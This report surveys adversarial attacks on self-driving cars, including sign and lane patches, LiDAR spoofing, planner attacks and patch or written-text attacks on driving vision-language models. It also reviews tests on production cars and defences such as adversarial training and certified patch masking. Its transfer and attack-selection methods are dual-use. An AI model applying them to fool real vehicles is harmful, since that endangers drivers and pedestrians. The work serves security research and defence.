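The generator's training data limits the method. Without extra guidance, the generator produced working stop signs 82.2% of the time but working Chinese speed limit signs only 14.6% of the time, because its training data included few of them. Ma and colleagues overcame much of this limitation by giving the generator a reference image to imitate.

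In a driving simulator, their false stop signs always caused an unnecessary emergency stop, while the older attacks never did. Other researchers had less consistent results. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put false stop signs on the T-shirts of pedestrians, who could walk alongside the car to stay in view. In several tests the detector often identified a stop sign but the car did not stop, for reasons the researchers leave to future work. The detector's success rate alone can therefore overstate the danger.

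An attacker can also change the light on a real sign instead of the sign itself. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80. Another group used flickering LEDs to create stripes that the camera recorded but people could not see. Many cameras record an image row by row, so a light that flickers fast enough brightens some rows and not others. The LED attack exploits the camera as well as the model, and a company cannot hide how a common type of camera works.

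### Shifting the lane

Lane-keeping software finds the edges of the lane and steers the car between them. In 2021, Takami Sato and colleagues attacked the lane-keeping in openpilot, driver-assistance software whose trained model anyone can download. They designed a patch for the road surface that looked like ordinary dirt. According to Gupta and Passerone, the patch moved the detected lane to the left, and the car followed it.

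This calculation is more complicated than one for a sign because each steering movement changes what the camera sees next. The attacker has to predict how the car will respond to the first frame, work out how the patch will look from the new position, and repeat this along the whole patch. Being able to run the actual steering model helps a great deal. Khan and colleagues list the study as black-box, but the researchers worked with openpilot's own model, so the study is better evidence of what an attacker can do with white-box access.

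Even a small steering error can be dangerous. At 100 km/h, a car pointing two degrees off course moves sideways by almost a metre every second. A 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane would cross the line in about a second, leaving an inattentive driver little time to take over. An attacker facing a hidden lane model would have to design the patch using a substitute model, and small differences between the two models could add up as the car moved along the patch.

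### False and missing laser reflections

Many self-driving cars also carry LiDAR, a sensor that sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections. If a reflection returns after time *t*, the object is at distance

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light. A reflection after 200 nanoseconds means an object 30 metres away. If a pulse from somebody else's laser arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor may record an object at 15 metres that does not exist. An attacker can also send so many pulses that the sensor loses the real reflections, and with them a real object.

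Until recently, researchers had demonstrated this only on vehicles moving at 5 km/h or less, from at most 15 metres away. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a device that tracks an approaching car from about 110 metres. They tested it on a private road with a pedestrian standing near the lane and a LiDAR-equipped car driving past at up to 60 km/h. The table shows how often the detection software missed the pedestrian at that speed, with the miss rate without an attack in brackets:

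| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon sensor | Hesai AT128 sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% (6%) | 100% (0%) |
| 40–50 m | 100% (11%) | 100% (30%) |
| 30–40 m | 100% (0%) | 87% (47%) |
| 20–30 m | 96% (0%) | 50% (51%) |
| 10–20 m | 85% (0%) | 72% (50%) |

A car needs about 20 metres to brake from 60 km/h, not counting reaction time. With the Livox sensor, the pedestrian stayed almost invisible until the car was that close. The Hesai sensor marks its pulses with a timing pattern so that it can reject others, and the researchers needed a more elaborate attack to get past it. Between 20 and 30 metres, that attack made no difference because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without it.

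A person drove the car in these tests. The researchers also attacked a small vehicle driven by Autoware, an open-source driving system, at much lower speeds for safety. The vehicle hit an inflatable car at 5 km/h, although it had stopped for that car when there was no attack. It also stopped for a nonexistent wall while travelling at 15 km/h.

None of this required the weights of a neural network. In the Autoware tests, the detection software grouped nearby laser points into objects, so there was no trained model to hide. Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks on LiDAR mostly assume white-box knowledge, but Sato and colleagues use "white-box" to mean knowing the order in which the sensor scans its surroundings. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated LiDAR attacks for testing defences, points out that scan patterns are publicly available. The attacker can identify the sensor from its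 appearance or from documents, according to *SLAMSpoof* (2025). Newer sensors vary their timing at random, which stops attackers from placing false objects precisely but not from hiding real ones.

Cars also use LiDAR to estimate their position by matching the current scan against earlier ones or a map. False points can pull this estimate away from the true position. Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where many real features keep the match stable. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, had much more success there by changing the false points over time so that the scans match incorrectly.

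Some sensor attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how flat mirrors redirect a LiDAR's beams so that objects seem to appear or vanish. The researchers measured the effects on Autoware's perception and used a simulator to test how they affected driving.

Cameras have an equivalent weakness. Gupta and Passerone describe "phantom" attacks, in which an electronic display shows a pedestrian, a vehicle or a false speed limit, making the car brake or speed up. These attacks require no calculation, and a better detector may be more likely to mistake a realistic picture for the real thing. The same is true of a photograph held up to a face matcher.

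### Making the planner choose a bad path

Even if the car detects everything correctly, an attacker can target the stage that decides where to go. Many recent end-to-end systems start with a fixed list of possible paths. A network scores each path using the camera images, and the car takes the highest-scoring one.

Suppose a planner scores staying behind a lorry at 0.52 and pulling forward into it at 0.49. An attacker only has to change the difference by slightly more than 0.03 to make the planner switch. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack called DERAIL that works this way. It uses the planner's weights to find image changes that favour braking suddenly, drifting sideways or driving forward regardless of traffic.

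They tested four open planners on recorded driving scenes, with a simulator working out where each chosen path would lead. In one version they changed each pixel of the front camera image by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. In the other, they digitally added a patch to a nearby vehicle. The table shows the share of scenes that ended in a collision that was the car's fault, before and after each attack:

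| Planner | Altered camera image | Patch on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

Bouzidi and colleagues also report a 100% success rate for the altered images, but they count any fall in the driving score as a success. By that measure, a patch with a random texture succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases even though collisions hardly increased, so the collision rates are more informative.

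The first version of the attack requires access to the signal between the camera and the computer, and an attacker with that much control may have simpler ways to cause a crash. The patch is more realistic, but the researchers tailored each patch to one recorded drive and tested it on that same drive. An attacker who sticks a patch on a van cannot know in advance which scenes it will appear in, so it would probably work less well.

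In this study, the attack was much less effective when the model was hidden. A change calculated on one planner had almost no effect on another of a different design. The researchers call the variety of today's planners "a meaningful, if unintentional, barrier" to black-box attacks. Changes transferred partly between the three GTRS planners, which share a backbone. A change calculated on GTRS-DP raised GTRS-Dense's collision rate from 6.3% to 10.1%, while one calculated on GTRS-Dense itself raised it to 20.3%. The researchers had made no special effort to help the attack transfer, and they expect that preparing it on several planners at once would work better.

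### Three driving models and one billboard

Vision-language models give an attacker another target, because they describe the scene and recommend an action in words. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) attacked three open driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, they designed a patch on a bus shelter to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian on a crossing. In the other, they designed a patch on a motorway billboard to make it recommend turning right, into a concrete barrier.

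The researchers did not use the models' weights. They refined each patch by querying one model about 6,000 times, then showed it to the other two without changing it. These are the shares of frames in which each model recommended the dangerous action at the crossing:

| Patch prepared on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
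| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

To compare the models, the researchers calculate a transfer rate:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{ij}}{\text{ASR}_{ii}}$$

ASR stands for attack success rate. The numerator is the success rate of a patch prepared on model *i* and tested on model *j*, and the denominator is its success rate on model *i* itself. The Dolphins patch has a success rate of 76.0% on Dolphins and 58.3% on OmniDrive, so its transfer rate to OmniDrive is 58.3 divided by 76.0, or 77%. A poor attack can still have a high transfer rate. If a patch worked in 10% of frames on its original model and 9% on another, its transfer rate would be 90%.

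Fernandez and colleagues report transfer rates of 73% to 91% at the crossing. They say that transfer was strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which both use vision encoders based on CLIP, a public network trained to match images with text. A vision encoder turns the camera image into features for the language model to interpret. But their figures do not support this claim. They report that the LeapVAD patch transferred to OmniDrive at a rate of 85%, but they divided by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead of LeapVAD's 71.7%. Their definition gives 101%, the highest rate of all, even though they treat OmniDrive's encoder as the one that differs from the other two. The motorway results contain the same error.

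This correction does not change the main finding that a patch prepared on any of the three models worked on the other two more than half the time. A related paper, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), found that without a patch the same models recommended the dangerous action in only 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. With a patch, the bad advice lasted for an average of six to eight frames in a row, or three to four seconds, which is too long to be filtered out by software that ignores brief errors.

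The evidence is limited because each success rate comes from five simulated runs per scenario, and the researchers counted recommendations, not crashes. All three models also relied on a camera alone, while a real car might have another sensor or a simple braking rule that overrides the model's advice.

### Written commands

Since a vision-language model can read, an attacker can try to mislead it with words. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, describe two earlier such attacks. Chung and colleagues automatically generated misleading text to place in traffic scenes, so that the model would draw false conclusions about all or part of the scene. PG-Attack combined deceptive text with small changes to the image and treated the target as a black box.

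Such an attack exploits the model's ability to read text, which developers want it to have. A car should understand a handwritten "road closed" sign, so it cannot ignore all text outside official signs. The attacker needs to know or guess that the car's model can read, and can test wordings on a public model. Hiding the weights therefore protects less against this attack than against a calculated pattern. However, people can read the text too, so a sign telling cars to ignore pedestrians will not stay up for long on a busy street.

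### The public part of a hidden system

A hidden driving model, like a hidden face matcher, may be built on a public encoder. An attacker then has white-box access to the encoder and can look for image changes that distort its features, regardless of how the private layers process them.

Bin Jahlan and colleagues tested this approach on recorded driving videos. They used LanguageBind, a public video encoder, to calculate changes to the videos, then showed the altered videos to three models that they treated as hidden. On one collection of videos, the attack succeeded 83% of the time against Video-LLaVA, 96.5% against Qwen2.5-VL and 47.1% against Dolphins, the only one of the three built for driving. Video-LLaVA uses LanguageBind as its encoder, so a shared encoder cannot explain why the attack worked better on Qwen2.5-VL. These rates may also be too high, because success was measured by comparing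 the words in a model's descriptions before and after the attack, and a harmless rewording can count as a success.

More controlled comparisons provide the best evidence that shared parts matter. Changes transferred between Bouzidi and colleagues' planners only when the planners had the same backbone, and even then the changes lost much of their effect. Arakelyan and colleagues' attacks on public backbones were also much less effective once the developer had retrained all of the weights.

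A car maker that builds on a public encoder can therefore regain some of the benefit of secrecy by retraining the whole network on its own driving data. This costs more, and the car maker has to keep the retrained weights secret in every car that carries them. Car makers rarely disclose which encoders they use or how much they retrain them, so outsiders cannot tell how many cars on the road have this weakness.

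## What happened when researchers tested commercial cars

An outsider can test whether an altered sign fools a car by driving the car past the sign and watching the dashboard, without knowing which encoder the car uses. Wang and colleagues did this with four production cars, in what they call the first large-scale test of its kind. Most of the attacks had no effect, but two of them hid a stop sign from one of the cars on every run.

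### Four cars on a car park roof

The four cars were 2023 and 2024 models. To protect the makers, Wang and colleagues call them C1 to C4 and reveal only that they are four of these five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 could read stop signs, C3 and C4 could read speed limits, and C2 could read both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

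Wang and colleagues chose three sign-hiding attacks, RP₂, SIB and FTE, because the inventors of each had already shown that printed versions worked on models other than the one used to prepare them. No code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors. On the inventors' own models, the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better. The researchers then prepared each attack on two public substitute models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two substitutes and five functions make 30 combinations.

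On sunny afternoons, the researchers drove the cars towards the signs on the empty roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres away, and tested each combination three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or when passing a 25 mph sign. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked and two worked on all three runs, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against models that the attacks had not been prepared on:

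| Attack | Success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE failed on all four cars, although it had seemed the strongest attack before these tests and its inventors had reported fooling a production car, which they did not identify. Both successes were against C2's stop sign recognition, and no attack fooled the same car's speed limit recognition.

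For that one function, hiding the model did not protect against an attacker with a public substitute model and a printer. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer but could not explain it. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the reader to avoid false alarms, or that the reader may use an older design.

UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, opens its announcement of the study with a line about the "low cost and ease" of sticker attacks. The announcement also mentions tricking cars into seeing signs that do not exist, but the tests on the four cars covered only hiding real signs.

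Three runs are too few to show that an attack doesn't work, because one that succeeds 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues reply that each run already gives the car many chances to detect the sign, and that earlier tests on real cars tried each attack only once. They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every sale by the five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four of them.

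### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

To test whether the cars keep signs in memory, the researchers parked each one, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the empty spot. C1 did not keep any signs in memory, but C2, C3 and C4 behaved every time as if the sign were still there. The speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the spot, and C2 kept showing a stop sign until it had passed the spot.

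This memory makes the usual way of scoring attacks misleading. Researchers normally report the share of camera frames in which an attack works. Suppose an attack never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second half, for a score of 50%. An attack meant to hide a sign would fail, because the car would register the sign in the first half and remember it, while one meant to create a false sign would succeed, because the car would register the false sign in the second half.

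Wang and colleagues therefore propose two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for attacks that make a false sign appear:

$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{\text{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{\text{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

The approach has length *d* and is divided into *n* equal stretches, and *fᵢ* is the share of frames in stretch *i* in which the attack works. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the shortest time the sign reader needs to register a sign. Dividing *d* by *vt* gives the number of separate times the car could register the sign during the approach.

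If there are *m* such moments, all independent, and the attack has the same chance *p* of succeeding at each, the measures reduce to *p*^m for hiding a sign and 1 − (1 − *p*)^m for creating one. The earlier attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment succeeds 35% of the time over ten moments and about 12% (0.9^20) over 20. The one that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment succeeds 65% of the time over ten moments and about 88% over 20.

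If a car can register a sign in a tenth of a second, it has roughly twenty moments to do so over 30 metres at 50 km/h. But the experiments show only that one second is enough. If the car needs the full second, it has about two moments, and the same hiding attack succeeds 81% of the time. Real moments are also not independent, which makes hiding a sign easier than the simple formula suggests and creating a false one harder.

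The low speed of the tests also helped the cars. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, so the last 50 metres took about 22 seconds. At 30 mph, the same distance takes less than four seconds. The cars therefore had about six times as long to register each sign as they would on an ordinary street, where some attacks that failed on the roof might work.

### How much of the protection came from secrecy

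The commercial models were hidden, and most attacks on them failed. It would be easy to give secrecy the credit. Wang and colleagues checked this indirectly by photographing printed attacks outdoors, running research models on the pictures, and calculating what a sign reader with memory would have done. In the table, "known" means that they had prepared the attack on the model it was tested on, and "hidden" is the average for six other models:

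| Attack | Known: frames in which it worked | Known: success with memory | Hidden: frames in which it worked | Hidden: success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Even if an attacker knew the model completely, RP₂ and FTE would have hidden the sign from a sign reader with memory less than 7% of the time. So the way a car's software uses detections can make it resistant to these attacks, even if the model's weights leaked. Some of the protection that a car maker might attribute to secrecy probably comes from this design.

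The table does not show how much knowing the model helps, though, because the known and hidden models were different networks, and some were easier to fool. RP₂ and FTE did better against the hidden models than the known ones, and not knowing the model cannot explain that. Knowing the model does seem to have helped SIB, the strongest of the three when the model was known. Its success rate was 45.1% against the known model and 12.4% against the hidden ones.

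The inventors also designed these attacks without knowing about the memory. RP₂ hid the sign in every frame beyond 25 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would have registered it. An attacker with the weights could find that gap and try to close it. Without them, he would learn only that the car had displayed the sign. Secrecy may therefore protect better against attacks designed around the memory than it did against these older ones.

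Memory doesn't explain the pattern among the four cars either. C1 had no memory and resisted all six attacks on it, while C2's stop sign reader had memory and was the only function that failed. Something else, perhaps the detector itself, must have made the difference in those two cases. The researchers didn't have the weights of the commercial models, so they ran no white-box test of a real car. A manufacturer could settle whether hiding the weights protects a sign reader by giving testers the weights of one and letting them attack it with and without them.

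Memory helps attacks that create false signs. SIB also has a version that creates a false stop sign. When the model was known, this version worked in only about a third as many frames as the hiding version, but its calculated success rate with memory was 87.6%. When the model was hidden, the rate was still 64.2%.

### Earlier successes on real cars

Researchers had fooled production cars before. For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, trained their own sign classifiers and used them to design about 1,500 altered speed limit signs. They showed these on a television to a camera connected to a different classifier and kept roughly the 100 that fooled it most reliably. They then chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove a car past them at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the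 Negev desert.

About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those did so on almost every lap. The researchers had at first expected fewer than 5% to transfer to the car. They had no access to its model and saw only which sign it reported. The signs had already passed a strict selection, and the 40% includes cases in which the sign reader froze for about a minute. The selection is the most worrying part for anyone who relies on secrecy. It is very hard to predict whether a particular attack will transfer, but an attacker can make many, test them on a second model of their own, and take only the best to the road.

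In 2020 the security company McAfee described an attack on two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from Mobileye. Stickers designed using McAfee's own classifier made the cars read a 35 mph sign as 85 almost immediately. The researchers then removed stickers one by one to see when the attack would stop working, and found that a single piece of black tape was enough. With an older version of Tesla's cruise control, the misread sign made the car accelerate towards 85 mph until the driver braked.

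The substitute model got the researchers started, but the final attack was so simple that somebody might have found it by experimenting on a car. The hidden model made it harder to understand the fault than to find the attack. Steve Povolny, who led the research group, said he could not specify why the steps had to happen in a certain order because the system was proprietary, according to FenderBender's *Researchers Trick Tesla into Speeding* (2020). The attack did not work in McAfee's limited testing of a 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera. Neither company had announced plans to fix the older cameras.

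*Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by the Chinese technology company Tencent's Keen Security Lab, describes tests on a Model S whose Autopilot computer the researchers had taken over. The software was not encrypted, but they still treated the neural network as a black box because Tesla had converted its calculations to 8-bit numbers and compiled some layers into a form they could not easily read.

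The break-in let the researchers feed images straight into the network and read its scores. Each attempt took at least a second, which ruled out methods that need huge numbers of queries. They instead used a search that tries a group of altered images and moves the whole group towards the best ones. One barely visible alteration raised the network's estimate of rain from about 1% to 82%. Later, they showed an image they had computed on a television in front of the car, and the wipers came on.

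The laboratory's lane experiments had earlier shown a similar difference to the one between hiding a sign and creating one. The researchers could make Autopilot miss a real lane line only by using patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. But a few small stickers at a junction made it detect a false lane that led into oncoming traffic. The researchers suspect that Tesla had trained the network on many worn and broken lines. Such training would help it recognise damaged lines, but might also make it accept a few marks as a line.

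According to Tencent Keen Security Lab, Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can take over at any time and should be ready to do so. A driver must be watching the road to do this, but George McGee was looking for his phone when his Tesla crashed in Key Largo.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

If memory makes false signs easier to plant, newer attacks that plant them should work well on real cars. Ma and colleagues, who include two of the researchers from the four-car study, tested their logo-like patterns on cars from two leading brands. One pattern imitated a 5 km/h limit sign and the other a sign warning of children crossing. The researchers drove past each pattern ten times, with it either in front of the car or to the side, while a back-seat passenger watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away to clear its memory. The cars displayed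 the false sign in 97% of runs, although the researchers had no access to the cars' models.

This result contrasts sharply with the 6.67% for hiding signs, although the cars, signs and attacks all differed. The researchers, who did not name the car brands, recorded only what the cars displayed, so the result does not show that either car would have slowed down. In a survey, 21% of volunteers also mistook one of the group's patterns for a real stop sign, while 90% recognized a genuine one.

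Other recent studies used parts of commercial cars. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) investigated why Teslas on Autopilot had crashed into parked emergency vehicles 16 times. They filmed a car with flashing emergency lights through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, then ran four public detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the video showed a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights on, it repeatedly dropped, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. The problem occurred mainly in the dark, and the researchers also found it in footage from six other commercial driver-assistance cameras.

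An attacker could exploit this by switching on such lights, without knowing anything about the car's detection model. Tesla keeps its detector secret, so Feldman and colleagues could not confirm the possible safety fault, and they warn that their explanation may not match the real cause of the crashes. The US road safety agency NHTSA told them it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws.

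Several attacks published in 2026 have not been shown to work on a production car. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives ahead of the victim's car and displays changing patterns to lead it to a destination the attacker chooses. This worked on 34 of 39 routes in a simulator, and the researchers also tried it on a model car. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes written signs that misdirected a small robotic car in good and bad light. Results from simulators and small cars may not apply to production cars. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which also used small research cars, cites earlier work in which attacks hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but failed to affect the complete driving system.

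None of these studies tested a robotaxi, although Waymo now carries passengers in 11 major American cities, according to Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same* (2026). An outsider can hire a ride in a Waymo but cannot drive one past the same sign thirty times on a private track. This lack of access probably hinders attackers more than hidden weights do, but it also keeps independent researchers from checking how well robotaxis resist attacks. The sign-reading results are a poor guide to robotaxis because the cars tested mostly appear to rely on a camera alone, while a robotaxi also has LiDAR, radar and detailed maps.

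### Misuse on public roads

People have interfered with robotaxis without needing any knowledge of a neural network. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped them by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. A prankster covered by Fortune got 50 Waymos sent to one street by having people order them.

None of the researchers who tested commercial cars reports a case of someone deliberately fooling a car's model to hurt somebody. McAfee called its work "highly academic". Tesla told Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by anything in the laboratory's report. Feldman and colleagues do not describe any of the 16 crashes into emergency vehicles as an attack and cite driver distraction as a primary cause.

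One likely reason is that an attacker has easier options. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, which deceives human drivers as well. In most of the cars tested, the driver would also see the real sign and could ignore the display.

The lack of known cases is still weak evidence that nobody has tried. A piece of tape on a sign looks like ordinary damage, and it may be gone before anyone investigates. A driver who sees the wrong speed limit on the dashboard will probably blame the car. The manufacturer can detect tampering more easily, because it can check whether many of its cars have misread the same sign.

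## Defences that hold when the attacker knows the model

A manufacturer that notices many cars misreading the same sign learns of an attack only after it has happened. To prevent attacks even if its model's weights leak, it needs a defence that works against an attacker who knows the model. Researchers have often wrongly believed they had such a defence.

### Defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, all meant to withstand an attacker who has the model's weights. Seven of them worked by disrupting the gradient, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, and published their results before the conference opened.

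The toy model from earlier shows how such a defence fails. It scores an input as 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5 and outputs yes if the score is positive. Suppose the defender first rounds each input to one decimal place. Tiny changes to the input (0.2, 0.7) now leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. He can get around this by ignoring the rounding when he calculates the gradient:

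$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here *g* is the rounding, *f* is the model and *x̂* is the current input. The attacker follows the gradient and again lowers *x*₁ and raises *x*₂. The input (0.1, 0.8) changes the answer from yes to no, as it did without the defence.

Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient was different every time. To attack these, the researchers averaged the gradient over many random alterations. Six of the seven defences that relied on spoiled gradients were between 0% and 9% accurate under attack.

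Hiding a model's gradient, much like hiding its weights, makes a harmful change harder to calculate but leaves the model just as sensitive to that change. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that a defence relies on hidden gradients. One is that a black-box attack does better than a white-box one. Extra knowledge cannot make an attacker worse off, so the white-box attack must be badly designed for that defence. Some developers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it is not.

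Researchers now expect the designers of a defence to test it with an adaptive attack, one built for that defence by someone who knows how it works. This applies Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks. However, people are not very good at attacking their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, and concluded that such testing cannot be automated.

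Automated tests are still a useful minimum. AutoAttack combines four attacks that need no tuning. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that AutoAttack's inventors used it to retest more than 50 defended models and found that the original papers had often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

### Training on attacks

The two defences that did not rely on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep it small even after an attacker has made the worst change he can to every image:

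$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]^N} \ell(x + \delta; y; F_\theta) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights of model *F*, *x* is a training image with *N* pixel values, and *y* is its correct label. The inner part finds the change δ, of at most ε per pixel value, that raises the loss ℓ the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss. In practice, the developer attacks each image with projected gradient descent and trains on the result. If the attack takes ten steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

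Against Athalye and colleagues, the better of the two adversarially trained models kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its successors do much better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections, including ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories:

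| Collection | Largest change, in brightness steps out of 255 | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures as the best ordinary one. Some of that gap comes from differences in architecture, but when Bunzel compared models with the same architecture, adversarial training still lowered accuracy by an average of about 8 to 14 percentage points on these three tests.

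Vendors would find it very hard to sell a face recognition system with a loss of that size, because an algorithm that missed only 1.1% of genuine pairs ranked 112th in a NIST test. The loss was measured on object recognition, though, and could be smaller for faces. Models that resist altered images also tend to leak more information about the faces they were trained on.

Driving software often uses segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a category such as road or pavement. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that researchers have studied the robustness of segmentation much less than that of naming the object in a picture. Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of change the developer trained on. A model trained to withstand faint changes across the whole image may still fail when somebody puts a bright sticker on a sign.

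### Masking out a sticker

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can change the model's prediction. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents such a defence against adversarial patches, and it works with any image classifier.

Suppose a sticker makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit. The defender does not know where the sticker is, so the software covers parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. It spaces them closely enough that at least one mask hides the whole sticker, wherever it is. The software then works as follows:

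1. It classifies the picture once with each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes a mask that gave a minority answer, leaves it in place and adds every mask in the set in turn as a second one.
3. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, it returns that answer. Otherwise it moves on to the next mask that gave a minority answer.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

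Most masks leave the sticker visible, so the majority answer is "speed limit". With the mask that hides the sticker, the answer is "stop", and adding a second mask does not change it, so "stop" passes the test. A wrong minority answer fails because its first mask left the sticker visible, and one of the second masks will hide it and change the answer to "stop".

All this assumes that the model can still read the sign with two masks over it. The guarantee therefore covers a picture *x* with the correct label *y* only if

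$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } m_0, m_1$$

where ⊙ means applying a mask. For such a picture, the attacker may know the weights and the positions of the masks, put the sticker anywhere and print anything on it. But the sticker must be no larger than the size the defender planned for, and the standard version allows only one.

Xiang and colleagues' defence guaranteed the right answer for 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Its accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, close to that of an undefended model. *PatchDEMUX*, a 2025 extension to pictures with several labels, still treats it as the best defence of its kind for pictures with a single label.

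*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% on the same test with a single round of masks, but that figure is less well supported. If six masks hide the patch, the software looks for an answer that appears exactly six times. The paper's theorems show that enough masks hide the patch, but they do not rule out an attacker changing that count. If the attacker's pattern lets a seventh mask also give the right answer, the software may fall back on the majority answer, which is wrong.

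Traffic signs are harder to certify than most objects because a mask can hide the only part that distinguishes one sign from another. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to German signs with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. Their 36 masks gave 666 combinations to check. With an ordinary ResNet-50, they could certify only 4.8% of the pictures. With a smaller network, they certified none of the 651 speed limit signs, because 30, 50 and 80 look alike once a mask covers the digits.

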